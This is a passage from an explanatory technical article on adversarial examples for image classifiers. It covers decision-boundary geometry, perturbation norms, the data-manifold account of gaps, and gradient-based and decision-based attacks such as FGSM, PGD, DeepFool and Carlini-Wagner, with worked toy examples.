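# Adversarial perturbations as a search for the decision boundary, and the role of gaps between training points

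## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the space between training points

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, found by optimisation, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical illustration, a photograph of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after computed noise, invisible to the eye, is added. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that other kinds of classifier, including logistic regression and tree-based models, have the same weakness. Most of the detailed evidence, though, comes from neural networks that classify images.

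An attack computes a perturbation by searching for a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. On ordinary networks, this search nearly always succeeds, and it ends very close to the original image. One common explanation is that the training set holds a limited number of images while the space of possible images is vast, so training leaves the classifier's output unconstrained almost everywhere. Testing this explanation first requires a way to describe that space and measure distances in it.

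### From pixels to a boundary

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses numbers between 0 and 1, with three for each pixel of a colour image. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The handwritten digits of MNIST, an older collection, are points in 784 dimensions.

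A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns a score for every class. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually read as probabilities. The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted class.

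The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal, as *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) formally defines it. A tie between lower logits, such as those for cat and dog at an image the network labels a truck, does not change the label. The boundary divides the input space into regions, and the network gives the same label throughout each one. One can track an input's movement towards the boundary by subtracting the highest other logit from the logit of the correct class. This difference is positive while the label is correct, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it.

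Training a network and attacking it both use the gradient of a loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. The gradient is a list of slopes that describe how fast the loss changes as each variable changes. During training, the images stay fixed and the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, vary. The gradient has one entry per weight, and each step moves the weights to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, using a gradient with one entry per pixel value. The same backward calculation through the layers produces both gradients, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it.

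### Measuring the size of a perturbation

How small a perturbation is can be measured with a norm, and four are in common use. L0 counts how many pixels have changed. L1 adds up the absolute changes. L2 is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any one value, regardless of how many others change.

The same change can be small in one norm and large in another. If an attack shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 256, the change has an L-infinity size of about 0.03, an L2 size of about 1.7 and an L1 size of about 96. If the attack instead changes only one colour value in one pixel, from 0 to 1, the size is 1 in all four norms. This second change is about thirty times larger than the first in L-infinity but about a hundred times smaller in L1. Carlini and Wagner concede that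 no norm matches human perception perfectly. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a change has the same L-infinity size whether it affects one corner pixel or the whole picture. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little without a stated norm.

### Two ways to pose the search

Write x for the original image, y for its correct class and δ for the perturbation. In the first formulation the attack looks for the smallest δ that changes the answer:

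minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the classifier's answer at x + δ is not y, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

This is a minimum-norm attack, and the size of its ideal solution is the boundary distance of x. The second formulation fixes a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and looks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

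Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as two ways of settling the same trade-off. An attacker wants the network to be badly wrong and the change to the image to be tiny, but usually has to give up some of one for the other. A fixed-budget attack may end far beyond the decision boundary, at an image the network misclassifies with high confidence, whereas a minimum-norm attack stops as soon as it crosses the boundary.

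An image's distance from the decision boundary determines whether a perturbation within any given budget can change its classification. If the distance is 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.6 can succeed, but none of size 0.4 can. The distances of many images therefore give the robust accuracy at any budget, which is the share of images still classified correctly under every perturbation within that budget. For a neural network, however, there is no exact formula for the distance or for whether a perturbation within a given budget can succeed. An attack finds a crossing point that may not be the nearest, so Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat the distance it returns as an upper bound on the true one. If an attack finds no crossing point, one may still exist.

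Both problems also have a targeted form, in which the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. Carlini and Wagner observe that an attacker can also solve the untargeted problem by running a targeted attack for each wrong class and keeping the closest result, though this takes more computation.

### The distance to a straight boundary

The minimum-norm problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier, and most attacks on networks rely on it. With two classes, the classifier computes a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, b is a constant and the sign of f decides the class. The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, so a perturbation that reaches the boundary must satisfy w·δ = −f(x).

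How small can such a δ be? Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits the effect of a perturbation of given size: |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p, where p labels the norm that measures the perturbation and q is its partner, fixed by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Rearranging gives

‖δ‖p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖q,

and some choice of δ always attains equality. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, build an attack on this formula. The partner of L2 is L2 itself, while L1 and L-infinity are partners of each other. With two inputs, weights (3, 4) and a score of 10, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the results are:

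| Norm of the perturbation | Divide the score by | Distance | A smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | length of the weights, √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| L-infinity | sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7 | about 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |
| L1 | largest absolute weight, 4 | 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |

Each perturbation lowers the score by exactly 10. Under L2 the change is proportional to the weights, under L-infinity every input changes by the same amount, and under L1 the whole change goes to the input with the largest weight. Under L0 the distance is 1, since changing one input is enough.

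With more than two classes, the same calculation is repeated for each wrong class, using the differences between its logit and weights and those of the correct class. The smallest result is the distance to the boundary. A neural network's boundary is curved, but near a given image the network is roughly linear, with the slopes of the logit difference serving as the weights. The boundary can therefore be close either because the correct class has only a small lead or because that lead falls steeply. In L-infinity, the steepness is the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixel values, so many small slopes can make it large. If each of 3,072 values has a slope of only 0.1, the slopes sum to about 307, and changing every value by 0.016, about four brightness levels, can erase a lead of 5 logits.

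### Two kinds of gap

The gaps between training points that matter are the ones close to real images. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, but almost all of those are static that nobody will ever ask a classifier to label.

Researchers usually assume that natural inputs lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give each class its own manifold and stress the codimension, which is the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the manifold. It counts the independent directions that lead off the manifold. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images in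 one CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 10 by one method and 20 by another, in an input space of 3,072 dimensions. The higher estimate may well be too low, since the method underestimates when samples are few, but even if the true dimension were ten times higher, more than 2,800 directions would lead off the manifold.

Gaps, meaning regions near real data that contain no training points, can lie along the manifold or off it. Gaps along the manifold lie between training points. For example, the training set may have cars from the front and from the side but none from a certain angle in between, where the missing picture would be an ordinary photograph. Gaps off the manifold lie beside the training points and contain images such as a car from a familiar angle under a faint speckle that no lens would create. Collecting more ordinary photographs will not fill these off-manifold gaps.

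A small example shows how little training may constrain the boundary away from the data. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, and all real data lie on the horizontal axis, with one class to the left of −1 and the other to the right of 1. A classifier gives each point the score x₁ + c·x₂, where x₁ is the horizontal coordinate, x₂ the vertical one and c a weight, and its boundary is where the score is zero. On real data x₂ is always zero, so c doesn't affect the scores, the training loss or accuracy on fresh data. If c is 0, the boundary is a vertical line at distance 1 from the point (1, 0). If c is 100, the boundary is almost horizontal and passes about 0.01 from the same point. Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting.

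Training loss is an average over the training points, and neither sort of gap contains any, so the loss constrains the classifier there only indirectly, through whatever smoothness the network's design and the training procedure impose. Mądry and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples should not be surprising, because ordinary training minimises average loss, and classifying correctly under the worst nearby change is a separate task. To be robust in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's sense, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold, and this tube has the full dimension of the input space even where the manifold is only a curve.

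Test accuracy reveals some errors in the gaps between training points along the manifold, but almost none off the manifold. Test images are new draws from the same source as the training images, so they all lie on the manifold. They reveal errors in proportion to how common those errors are, so a fault that affects one natural image in a million will probably go undetected in a test set of 10,000.

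Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested which kind of gap an attack reaches. They built a data set of letters from 1,000 typefaces under random shifts, scalings and rotations, so that they knew the manifold exactly. They then attacked networks trained on this data and looked for the point of the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. When they forced the attack to stay on the manifold, it still succeeded, though with more difficulty, and produced visibly transformed versions of the original image that still showed the same letter. They class these as ordinary generalisation errors, which more training data reduces. The right angle is weaker evidence than it may seem, because in 3,072 dimensions a random direction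 typically has only about 8 per cent of its length along a 20-dimensional surface. Nearly any perturbation that ignores the manifold will therefore leave it steeply. The experiment does not yet explain why the decision boundary runs so close to the data in directions that leave the manifold.

### The discovery and the "pockets" conjecture

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the phenomenon in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which posed the minimum-norm problem in L2 and solved it approximately with a general-purpose optimiser. (Li and colleagues give equal credit to Biggio and colleagues, who studied classifiers more broadly the same year.) For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. One MNIST network with a test error of 1.54 per cent dropped to zero accuracy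 on its training images under perturbations averaging about 0.065 per pixel. Random noise some fifteen times as large made the digits barely readable, yet about half were still classified correctly, so the direction of a perturbation evidently matters far more than its size.

They also split the MNIST training set into two halves with no image in common and trained a network of the same design on each. Perturbations just large enough to make the first network misclassify every test image fooled the second only 5.9 per cent of the time, against 2.4 per cent for random noise of similar size. When enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, the same perturbations fooled the second network 43 per cent of the time, against 2.7 per cent for noise. The two halves have different gaps between their points, so gaps that depend on which digits were sampled cannot fully explain why perturbations transfer. Both halves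 do, however, have the same empty directions off the manifold.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to virtually every image, "much like the rational numbers" among the reals. Tanay and Griffin spelled out the analogy with a classifier that labels a number by its sign but reverses the label whenever the number is rational. It is right on practically every number drawn at random, yet there is an error arbitrarily close to each one. They then asked why a network would learn such a rule, which the guess doesn't explain. The analogy also can't hold literally, because the rationals take up no volume. Logits vary continuously with the input, so any input where a wrong class has the strictly highest logit is surrounded by a region where that class still has the highest logit. Recent measurements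 also point away from isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) find the boundary close to CIFAR-10 images across large, continuous subspaces.

### What a gap would have to explain

Training sets undoubtedly leave gaps between their points, but the gaps alone explain little about adversarial examples. Every test image that a network classifies correctly also lies in a gap. Gaps make errors possible but don't cause them, so an explanation also needs a reason why the decision boundary lies so close to the data when it could lie farther away.

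Other explanations of adversarial examples do not depend on gaps between training points. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes them to linear behaviour in many dimensions, where small slopes add up as described earlier. Tanay and Griffin object that the score for an unperturbed image also grows with the number of pixels. When they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier looked no fainter. Another proposal, which Salvatore and colleagues list among the main ones, is that networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the class in the training data. The decision boundary would then be close to the images because of these patterns.

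These accounts imply different results. If gaps are the cause, adding correctly labelled points inside them should push the boundary away, and in artificial problems where the true class is known for every possible input, errors should cluster where training data are missing. If the cause is fragile but predictive patterns, more data of the same kind should leave the boundary roughly where it was, and only removing those patterns from the training images should move it.

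## How attacks follow the gradient to the boundary

The gradient at a point gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest there, but not the distance to the decision boundary or how the slope changes along the way. The main attacks all use this local information. They differ in how far they move before computing a new gradient, which quantity they differentiate, and how they keep the perturbation small. All of them need the network's weights (white-box access). Most date from 2014 to 2021, and evaluators in 2026 still run several of them or close descendants.

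An example with a known answer makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the inputs are points in an unbounded plane, and the correct class leads the other by s = 4 − x₁² − x₂² logits. The boundary, where s = 0, is a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The attack starts at (1, 0), where the lead is 3. The nearest boundary point in L2 is (2, 0), at a distance of 1. The L-infinity distance is only about 0.82, because increasing both coordinates by that amount reaches the circle at about (1.82, 0.82). The lead falls fastest directly away from the origin, at a rate equal to twice the distance from the origin.

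### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes one step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with the rule

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. A targeted version moves against the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong class. If the loss were linear within the budget, no other change of the same L-infinity size could raise it more. The rule is therefore exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier. FGSM with an ε of 0.25 raised the error of one such model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The rule is only approximate for a neural network, but the same budget still caused a network trained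 on all ten digits to misclassify 89.4 per cent of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

From (1, 0), a budget of 0.8 takes FGSM to (1.8, 0), where the correct class still leads by 0.76, so the attack fails. A budget of 1.2 takes it to (2.2, 0), where the lead is −0.84, and the attack succeeds. At a budget of 0.9, FGSM fails, which could be mistaken for evidence that no permitted perturbation works. It stops at (1.9, 0), still inside the circle, although the permitted point (1.9, 0.9) lies outside. FGSM doesn't change the vertical coordinate because the vertical slope is zero at the starting point. That slope would become nonzero once the point left the horizontal axis, but FGSM computes the gradient only once.

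Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some data sets FGSM could not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε. The direction that raises the loss at the original image may not lead to a wrong answer farther from that image.

### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this approach, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard fixed-budget attack. (The name comes from descending the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.) It works as follows:

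1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. If the result lies outside the budget, project it back, that is, replace it with the nearest permitted point. Keep pixel values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
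5. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run ends in a wrong answer.

For L-infinity, the projection limits each value's change to at most ε. For L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. In the circle example, PGD without a random start never leaves the horizontal axis and fails at a budget of 0.9, just as FGSM does. If a random start instead puts it at (1.2, 0.1), both slopes are nonzero, so with steps of 0.3 it moves to (1.5, 0.4) and then (1.8, 0.7). A third step would reach (2.1, 1.0), which exceeds the budget in both coordinates, so the projection returns it to (1.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle.

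The projection has to happen within the loop. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran attacks with an L1 budget and added a cap on the change to any single colour value. Enforcing the cap after every step gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than running the attack without the cap and trimming the result. Trimming at the end discards part of the perturbation, and the optimiser cannot shift the removed amount to other pixels.

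Attacks with more steps and restarts find more errors. Mądry and colleagues tested networks that had undergone adversarial training, or training on perturbed images that an attack recomputes throughout. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight brightness levels, their network kept 56.1 per cent accuracy under FGSM, 50.0 per cent under seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent under twenty. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6 per cent under FGSM, 93.2 per cent under one 40-step run of PGD and 89.3 per cent under twenty restarts of 100 steps. Networks they trained only on FGSM examples with large budgets fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD.

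To estimate how many more errors a better search would find, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs for each image ended at many different places, with perturbations at nearly right angles to one another, but their final losses were almost the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. For their own networks, the conjecture has held up fairly well. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) listed the lowest accuracy anyone had found by then as 88.0 per cent on MNIST, against a claimed 89.6, and 44.0 per cent on CIFAR-10, against a claimed 44.7.

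Agreement among restarts is weaker evidence on an unfamiliar network, because every run can fail in the same way if the gradients are misleading everywhere near an image. Pintor and colleagues point to a defence where projected-gradient attacks all fail similarly.

A PGD run succeeds or fails at a single budget, so estimating a distance requires runs at several budgets. In the circle example, success at 1.2 proves that the boundary is no more than 1.2 away, but failure at 0.8 would not prove that it is more than 0.8 away to someone who didn't already know its shape.

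### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, computes a step length instead of taking one from the user. It treats the classifier as linear near the current point and applies the formula for the distance to a straight boundary, the lead divided by the steepness. Each iteration has two parts:

1. Estimate this distance for every wrong class from the logits and gradients at the current point, and pick the class with the smallest.
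2. Move straight to that class's approximate boundary. If the network's answer has not changed, repeat from the new point.

With two classes, the procedure is a form of Newton's method, which finds where a function equals zero by following its tangent.

At (1, 0) the lead is 3 and the slope is 2, so DeepFool moves 3/2 = 1.5 and lands at (2.5, 0). The label has changed, so it stops and returns a perturbation of 1.5, although the true minimum is 1.0. It overshoots because it extrapolates from the slope at the starting point, while the lead falls faster farther from the centre. Starting at distance r from the centre, it overestimates the minimum by a factor of (2 + r)/(2r), which is 1.5 at r = 1 but only about 1.03 at r = 1.9. At r = 0.1 the factor exceeds 10, because the slope near the centre is almost zero.

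A binary search removes the excess in this case. It tests the midpoint between (1, 0) and (2.5, 0), keeps the half that contains the change of label, and repeats. Ten halvings locate the crossing, at a distance of 1.0 from (1, 0), to within 0.0015. The search needs only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients. It finds the true minimum here because the line passes through the nearest boundary point. A search straight up from (1, 0) would find a crossing at a distance of 1.73, and further halving along that line would not reduce the distance.

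When the slope becomes gentler on the way to the boundary, the steps fall short instead. Starting outside the circle at (3, 0), DeepFool moves inwards to x = 2.17, then 2.006, then 2.00001, but never crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the point across.

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On a CIFAR-10 network, it found an average perturbation of 2.3 per cent of the image's L2 length in about 1.1 seconds. The original method of Szegedy and colleagues found 2.4 per cent but took over 50 seconds. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, with ε set so that it fooled the network on 90 per cent of the images, but its perturbations were about five times as long as DeepFool's. That comparison is somewhat unfair to FGSM, which spreads its change across every pixel and so produces a long perturbation in L2. In L-infinity,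 the norm FGSM was designed for, its perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

The DeepFool paper describes the attack as greedy. Each step moves toward the boundary nearest the current point, which may not be the boundary nearest the original image, and the attack stops once the label changes, without refining the result.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner treat the size of the perturbation and the wrong answer as two parts of a single sum. In its untargeted L2 form, the attack minimises

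‖δ‖² + c · max(lead of the correct class at x + δ, 0).

The first term keeps the perturbation short. The second reduces the lead to zero and then has no further effect, so going far past the boundary doesn't improve the objective. Replacing the zero with a negative number, −κ, makes the attack continue until the network is wrong by a margin of κ logits. Their original attack is targeted, and its second term measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit.

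The constant c sets how heavily the sum penalizes a correct answer, and the attack has to find a suitable value for it. In the circle example, with c = 0.25, the sum is smallest at (1.33, 0), where the gain from lowering the lead further is offset by the longer perturbation it requires. That point is still inside the circle, so the attack fails. With any c above 0.5, the sum is smallest on the circle itself, at a distance of 1.0. A binary search that has failed with 0.25 and succeeded with 1 next tries 0.625, which succeeds, and then about 0.44, which fails, so it converges on 0.5.

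In theory, every value of c above 0.5 gives the same answer here, but in practice a large c makes the first steps move towards misclassification with almost no regard for distance, and the search may end at a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that causes misclassification. The resulting perturbation was within 5 per cent of the best over all values of c for 70 per cent of images, and within 30 per cent for 98 per cent of them. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c varied between MNIST images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

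Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Trimming them after each step disrupts optimisers with momentum, which carry part of each step over into the next. Trimming inside the objective instead means that small changes to a value far past the limit have no effect, so its gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems with a change of variables. They write each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), a smooth function that always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise w without limits.

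The full procedure is slow. For each of 20 trial values of c, their tests ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes. The attack can also restart from random points no farther from the image than the best adversarial example so far, to reduce the risk of settling in a poor local minimum. Finally, it rounds each pixel to one of 256 brightness levels. Rounding can undo very small perturbations, in which case a further search adjusts one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. For L0, where gradient descent does not apply directly, the attack runs its L2 version repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contribute least, until it can freeze no more.

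### Which loss to follow

An attacker wants a wrong label, but the label changes abruptly at the decision boundary and has no useful slope anywhere else. Attacks therefore follow a smoother quantity. *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack* (Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman, 2019) describes the loss in attacks such as PGD as a proxy for misclassification. A high loss suggests a wrong label but doesn't guarantee one.

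Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can be a poor proxy when the network is very confident. With two classes, its gradient with respect to the image is

−(1 − p) × (gradient of the lead),

where p is the probability of the correct class. The direction is the one the attack needs, but the factor 1 − p shrinks rapidly as the lead grows. It is about 0.05 for a lead of 3 logits, 0.00005 for a lead of 10 and two billionths for a lead of 20. For a lead much above 100, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

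Multiplying every logit in the circle example by 100 doesn't change the boundary or any distance to it. But it raises the lead at (1, 0) to 300, so the computed cross-entropy gradient is zero and a PGD attack that uses it stays where it is. DeepFool is unaffected, since it divides a lead of 300 by a slope of 200 and again gets 1.5. The Carlini and Wagner attack also finds the same point as before, with a c one hundredth as large.

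Carlini and Wagner tested this choice by comparing seven losses. Two used the same formula, the highest other score minus the target's score, but one applied it to probabilities and the other to logits. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes and the tanh change of variables, the probability version succeeded for 44 per cent of images and the logit version for all. For the hardest target classes, the probability version succeeded for 18 per cent and the logit version again for all. They traced the failures to the constant c. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search was therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, so no single value would work for the whole search.

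Small gradients are less of a problem for attacks that don't use the gradient's length. FGSM and PGD in L-infinity use only its sign, so a gradient of one billionth works as well as a gradient of one, unless it has been rounded to zero. This may partly explain why PGD with cross-entropy works well on many networks. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 20 steps with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 45.8 per cent, slightly lower than the 46.8 per cent reached after 30 steps with the Carlini and Wagner loss. Using a logit difference removes the flattening caused by the softmax, but it cannot correct misleading gradients that have other causes deeper in the network.

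Evaluators now tend to use more than one loss. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues assembled attack sets for L1, L2 and L-infinity. Each set includes two versions of the same attack, one that uses cross-entropy as its loss and one that uses a ratio of logit differences.

### Adjusting the radius during the search

PGD searches well within a budget but doesn't know which budget to use, while the Carlini and Wagner attack finds a short perturbation at the cost of a long search for c. Rony and colleagues combined the strengths of the two in Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). It keeps a current radius and changes it at every step:

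1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and rescale it to a standard length, so that the network's confidence has no effect on the step.
2. Add it to the perturbation, which may change the perturbation's direction.
3. If the previous point fooled the network, shrink the radius by 5 per cent. If it didn't, enlarge the radius by 5 per cent.
4. Rescale the perturbation so that its length equals the new radius.

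The attack returns the shortest successful perturbation it finds. In the circle example, with the published starting radius of 1, the first step lands at (2.05, 0), outside the circle. The radius then shrinks to 0.9975, which is inside, and grows to 1.047, which is outside again. Each shrink followed by a growth multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful points gradually move inwards. After 39 steps, the shortest successful perturbation has length 1.001. In higher dimensions the direction also keeps changing, and the point moves along the boundary towards a closer part of it.

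DDN works only in L2. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), from Pintor and colleagues, extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. DDN always scales the perturbation to the full radius, which restricts the search for a good direction in other norms, especially sparse ones. FMN treats the radius as an upper limit and projects only when the perturbation exceeds it. In L0, the projection keeps as many of the largest changes as the radius allows and sets the rest to zero. FMN also follows the gradient of the logit difference instead of cross-entropy, and it shrinks its radius adjustments over time so that the oscillation around the boundary dies down.

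The initial radius doesn't have to be guessed either. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the radius to the current perturbation size plus DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance. From (1, 0) this gives 1.5, as before. But if the attack moves in steps of 0.6, its first step reaches (1.6, 0), where the lead is 1.44 and the slope is 3.2. The new radius is 0.6 + 1.44/3.2 = 1.05, and the next step lands at (2.05, 0). Recomputing the estimate closer to the boundary reduces the overshoot from 0.5 to 0.05.

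Pintor and colleagues distinguish these radius-adjusting methods from attacks that travel along the boundary, such as Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB). Once FAB reaches the boundary, it follows it towards the point nearest the original image. On the circle, a search that had reached (0, 2), which is 2.24 from the start, would move round towards (2, 0), at a distance of 1. FAB needs relatively few steps, but each one requires solving an optimisation problem that takes a fair amount of computation. It was designed for the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and one version targets each wrong class in turn.

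### Cost and typical failures

The number of gradients an attack computes is a fairer measure of its computational effort than running time, which depends on the hardware. The figures below come mainly from Mądry and colleagues' tests of PGD and Rony and colleagues' comparison of L2 attacks. The range for FMN comes from Scionis and colleagues' attack sets, which limit each run to 500 steps.

| Attack | Result | Gradients per image | Typical failure |
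|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes or no at one budget | 1 | The slope changes within the budget |
| PGD | Yes or no at one budget | 7 to 2,000 | Gradients vanish, or mislead every restart |
| DeepFool | A distance | About 25 to 98 | It stops at the first crossing, which may be far from the nearest |
| Carlini and Wagner | A distance | About 21,000 to 54,000 | With few steps, it finds a long perturbation or none |
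| DDN | A distance, L2 only | 100 to 1,000 | It settles on a crossing that is only locally nearest |
| FMN | A distance in any of the four norms | 50 to 500 | It settles on a crossing that is only locally nearest |
| FAB | A distance in L1, L2 or L-infinity | Few steps, but each is costly | It may follow the boundary to a point that is only locally nearest |

Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each of three collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini and Wagner attack computed about 36,000 gradients and found an average L2 distance of 0.154, while DDN found 0.150 with 100 gradients. On MNIST, the Carlini and Wagner attack found a slightly smaller average distance than DDN, 1.396 against 1.456. Limiting the Carlini and Wagner attack to 100 steps made its results only slightly worse on CIFAR-10 but roughly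 doubled its average distance on ImageNet. The full version took over 35 hours on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and DDN with 100 steps took under 10 minutes.

DeepFool's results varied much more. On ImageNet it found a median distance of 0.27, lower than either rival, though it failed on 1.5 per cent of the images. DDN also rounded its images to 256 brightness levels at every step, which can lengthen very small perturbations. On MNIST, DeepFool failed on about a quarter of the images. Its worst result was on a larger CIFAR-10 network with no defence, where its average distance was 0.51, compared with 0.13 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. With perturbations of up to 0.5, that network still classified 38.3 per cent of images correctly under DeepFool, but only 0.1 per cent under DDN.

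### Distances as upper bounds

The 38.3 per cent was a measurement error that made the network look more robust than it was. Such errors always overstate robustness, because an attack can never return a distance smaller than the true one. Finlay and colleagues contrast these upper bounds with lower bounds proved mathematically for a particular network, which are often far below any distance an attack can find.

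PGD can err as badly as DeepFool. Finlay and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with an L2 budget of 120/255. It fooled the network on 59.8 per cent of images, while their own attack fooled it on 99.9 per cent. A tester with only the PGD result might have concluded that the network was robust on about 40 per cent of images. No attack is the strongest in every setting, though. On ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, a repeated version of FGSM succeeded on 99.6 per cent of images and their attack on 95.2 per cent.

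Sometimes the results show that a search has fallen short. In Shirian and colleagues' experiments, every perturbation allowed under the cap on single values was also allowed without it, so a perfect search could never do better with the cap. Yet on one ImageNet network, a variant of PGD succeeded on 63.5 per cent of images without the cap and on 67.3 per cent with it. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to limited computation, since the extra constraint changes the optimiser's path.

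Attacks can only overestimate the distance to the boundary, so evaluators can combine them by running several on each image and keeping the smallest distance. Adding another attack never makes the estimate worse. Evaluators now use the older algorithms this way. FAB, for example, is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which Scionis and colleagues call the de facto standard for measuring robustness. Their own procedure starts with a pool of minimum-norm attacks and repeatedly adds the run that improves the result most relative to the number of forward and backward passes it makes through the network.

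The procedure selected FMN for L0, L1 and L-infinity. The main run of FMN used only 100 or 200 passes in L0 and L1, where further optimisation rarely shortened the perturbations enough to justify the extra computation, and 800 to 1,000 in L-infinity. DDN was available for L2, but the procedure did not select it. DDN may still be a strong attack, because the procedure scores an attack only by what it adds to those already selected. One of the attacks selected instead is a new version of PGD that adjusts its radius in the same way as FMN.

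## Attacks that start beyond the boundary and work back

The gradient attacks described above start at a correctly classified image and work outwards. An attack can also start at an input the network already misclassifies, however little it resembles the original image, and shrink the perturbation while keeping the input misclassified. This works even if the attacker sees only the predicted label, because a binary search between the starting input and the original needs only labels to find a point on the decision boundary.

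Starting points are easy to find. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can sample images of random noise until the network gives one, and an attacker who wants a particular class can start from a real image of that class. But the first boundary crossing is usually far from the original image. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) note in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that searching along a random direction gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of gradient attacks.

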